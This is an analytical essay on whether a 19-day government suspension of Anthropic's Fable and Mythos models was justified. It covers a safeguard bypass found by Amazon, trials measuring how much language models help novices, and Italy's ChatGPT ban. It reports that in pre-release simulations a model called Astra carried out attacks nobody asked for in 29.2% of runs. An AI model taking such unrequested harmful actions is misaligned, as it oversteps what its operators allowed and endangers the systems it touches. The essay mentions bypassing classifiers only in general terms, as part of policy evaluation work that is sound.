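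Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable had little advantage on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, so an American export order could not have kept it from Chinese military intelligence. If these tests are right, nearly all the harm from those tasks would have continued even with Fable restricted.

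Anthropic reported that the other models could do the tasks, but it didn't report how often they succeeded. A model that finds a vulnerability once in 50 attempts is a poor substitute for one that finds it every time. The tests also covered only what Amazon had asked Fable to do. A weaker model can match a stronger one on easy vulnerabilities and still fail on hard ones, the reason for keeping Mythos from the public. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of these rarer abilities, but nobody outside the company could check this.

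A small experiment could have tested both points. Investigators could have randomly assigned skilled testers to use either Fable with the bypass or the best alternative model, and asked them to break into copies of real systems on a closed network. If 60% succeeded with Fable and 20% with the alternative, fewer than 30 testers per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment might have taken a few days, and the investigators would not have had to publish the bypass.

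### Whether the suspension prevented anything

As with a shutdown, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the suspension worked. Fable was offline for 19 days. If leaving it available would have led to one serious attack a year on average, there would have been a 95% chance of no such attack in those 19 days even without the suspension. At an average of one a month, the chance would still have been above 50%.

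The argument for the suspension therefore depended on a hostile user finding or learning of the bypass, getting significant help from it, and being unable to get equally good help elsewhere. The suspension then had to cut that user off. Only this last step had strong evidence behind it, much as doctors had good evidence only that the arrhythmia drugs suppressed premature beats.

The suspension could also have caused harm by taking Mythos from its users, who were defending computer systems. Anthropic had already removed some of the safeguards for them, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. If blocking both models prevented 20 of every 100 attacks, but defenders without Mythos left open vulnerabilities that allowed 25 others, the number of attacks would rise from 100 to 105. Fear of foreign spies might still justify keeping Mythos from foreign partners,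 but it was a weaker reason to take it from American partners, whom the order did not target.

The suspension was easy to reverse. The models stayed on Anthropic's servers, and users had them back within three weeks, whereas American airlines waited 20 months to fly the 737 MAX again. But Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", and its reported terms covered how Anthropic could apply for a licence but not what evidence would end the restriction. Lutnick later said the restriction was lifted because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

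Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Most of the arguments on either side lacked this kind of measured result for a specific fault. But the result provides little evidence about other techniques, and if Anthropic was right that Amazon's technique only unlocked routine defensive work, blocking it prevented almost no harm. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though Anthropic gave no figure.

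A narrower restriction was possible in principle. Fable already passed some blocked requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could have sent that model every request related to computer security until the new classifier was ready. Officials might reasonably have replied that someone had just fooled the classifiers that would decide which requests to pass on.

A pause of a few days, to repeat Anthropic's comparison and search its records, would have been easy to defend. Officials had a credible warning, and the developer itself considered the model dangerous without safeguards. The published evidence gives much weaker support for a 19-day pause, because the main dispute was whether other models could do the same things, which could be tested quickly.

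### A randomised trial with novices

Researchers cannot randomly assign real attackers to have or lack a model, but they can randomise volunteers to measure how much a model helps with difficult tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks the volunteers worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers.

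The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit from language models.

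The researchers had planned for about 40% of people to succeed with language models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds. Other results favoured the models. Cell culture went well for 68.8% of people with them and 55.3% without, though the difference could be due to chance. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the language model group than of the other group reached the step.

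After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This can be turned into an estimate of what a restriction would achieve:

| True effect of access on success | Effect of removing access |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower limit) | 35% more successes |
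| 1.42 (estimate) | 30% fewer |
| 2.62 (upper limit) | 62% fewer |

Even at the upper limit, taking language models away from these volunteers would produce far less than a tenfold reduction. The control group had no language models, so blocking one company's model while leaving the others available would presumably have a smaller effect.

The trial didn't measure how much people gain from current models. The volunteers started with models available in June 2025 and got a few newer ones during the trial, including GPT-5, but Anthropic released Fable almost a year later. As of early October 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

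A model might help someone with years of laboratory experience much more than a novice, because that person can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It might also help them much less, if they already know what to do. In the trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but that comparison wasn't randomised, and those who were struggling may have asked for the most help.

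Results can also differ greatly between kinds of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on biology problems done on a computer. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). At that ratio, removing access would eliminate about three quarters of their correct answers.

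The gap between the two studies is plausible because a language model can write out an answer but can't do the physical work of a laboratory. People in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hacking happens on a computer, so the modest laboratory result is probably the less relevant of the two to the dispute over Fable. Neither study involved hacking, which is another reason to run the experiment with skilled testers.

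### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The downsides of a sudden restriction are easier to observe. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. People elsewhere in Europe kept their access, and the order was unrelated to how Italian programmers were working. This gave researchers a much better comparison group than they usually get without randomisation.

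David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the restriction and then recovered. Use of tools for evading internet blocks also rose. People in Italy who hid their location could keep using ChatGPT, so attackers can get around a restriction without switching to another model.

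The early result of 50% did not last. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two researchers, used records of more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine work. The effect of losing ChatGPT therefore seems to have varied in direction as well as size, and the 50% figure would be a bad basis for estimating the effect of another suspension.

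Programmers in 2023 had been using ChatGPT for only a few months. Companies have since built models into products that run all day, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that customers who had connected their systems to the suspended models could face interruptions. The law firm also points out that a company switching to another model may have to recheck its contracts and data rules. Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. Suspending a model after a year of use would probably be much more disruptive.

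Suppose a million people used Fable for work and each lost $5 a day by switching to a weaker model. The 19-day suspension would have cost $95 million. If the feared attack would cause $10 billion of damage and attackers had no alternative to Fable, the suspension would need more than about a 1% chance of preventing the attack to be worthwhile. If attackers could still cause 80% of the damage with other models, the chance of an attack would have to be nearly 5%.

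### Restrictions planned before release

Before releasing a model, developers can also decide who gets which capabilities. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access gradually through its Daybreak programme.

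Planning did not prevent an emergency over Fable. Anthropic had already divided its users into two groups in much the same way, but the government intervened because it thought people could get around the division. Anthropic has kept the arrangement, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes one model with a general version and a version for trusted users.

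Still, a planned restriction gives researchers time to measure how much better the new model is than those already available. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with the hacking classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web (September 2026). In simulations, Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure what the models did unprompted, but the same kind of side-by-side test could also measure how much they would help an attacker.

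The two kinds of restriction would also produce different data once in force.

| What researchers want to know | After a sudden withdrawal | During a planned restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to legitimate users | Compare their work before and after | Compare qualified applicants who get access with those still waiting |
| Substitution | See which other models they turn to | Try the blocked requests on other models |
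| Attacks prevented | Compare reported attacks before and after | Compare reported attacks with those in earlier periods |

The evidence in the last row is weak in both columns. Serious attacks are rare and often go unreported, and their number depends on many things besides one model. After a sudden withdrawal, researchers at least know the date on which access changed, but 19 days is too short to reveal much. A planned restriction provides no period of open access for comparison, and trusted users differ from everyone else, so their good behaviour shows little about what the public would do.

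A planned restriction is much better for measuring how restrictions help and harm defenders, because developers can randomise part of it. Suppose 200 hospitals and power companies qualify for the full version of a model, but the developer can support only 100 at first. It could choose the first 100 at random and count how many serious vulnerabilities each group finds and fixes over three months. The experiment would not reduce the number of organisations with access, since half would have to wait anyway. If the first group fixed twice as many vulnerabilities, regulators would know roughly how many fixes would be lost by cutting off such users in an emergency.

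Anthropic missed a similar opportunity in June, when it restored Mythos to some American organisations before others. If the order had been random among those the government approved, comparing organisations that regained access earlier and later would have shown how much losing the model harmed them.

Developers and governments could also agree beforehand on what would justify an emergency restriction. Anthropic is drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion measures substitution, and if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would score very low on it. Because the scale would be used to judge the companies drafting it, someone else should do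 the scoring. The draft that Anthropic described in June also didn't set a score above which a model should be taken offline, and without one a similar dispute could happen again.
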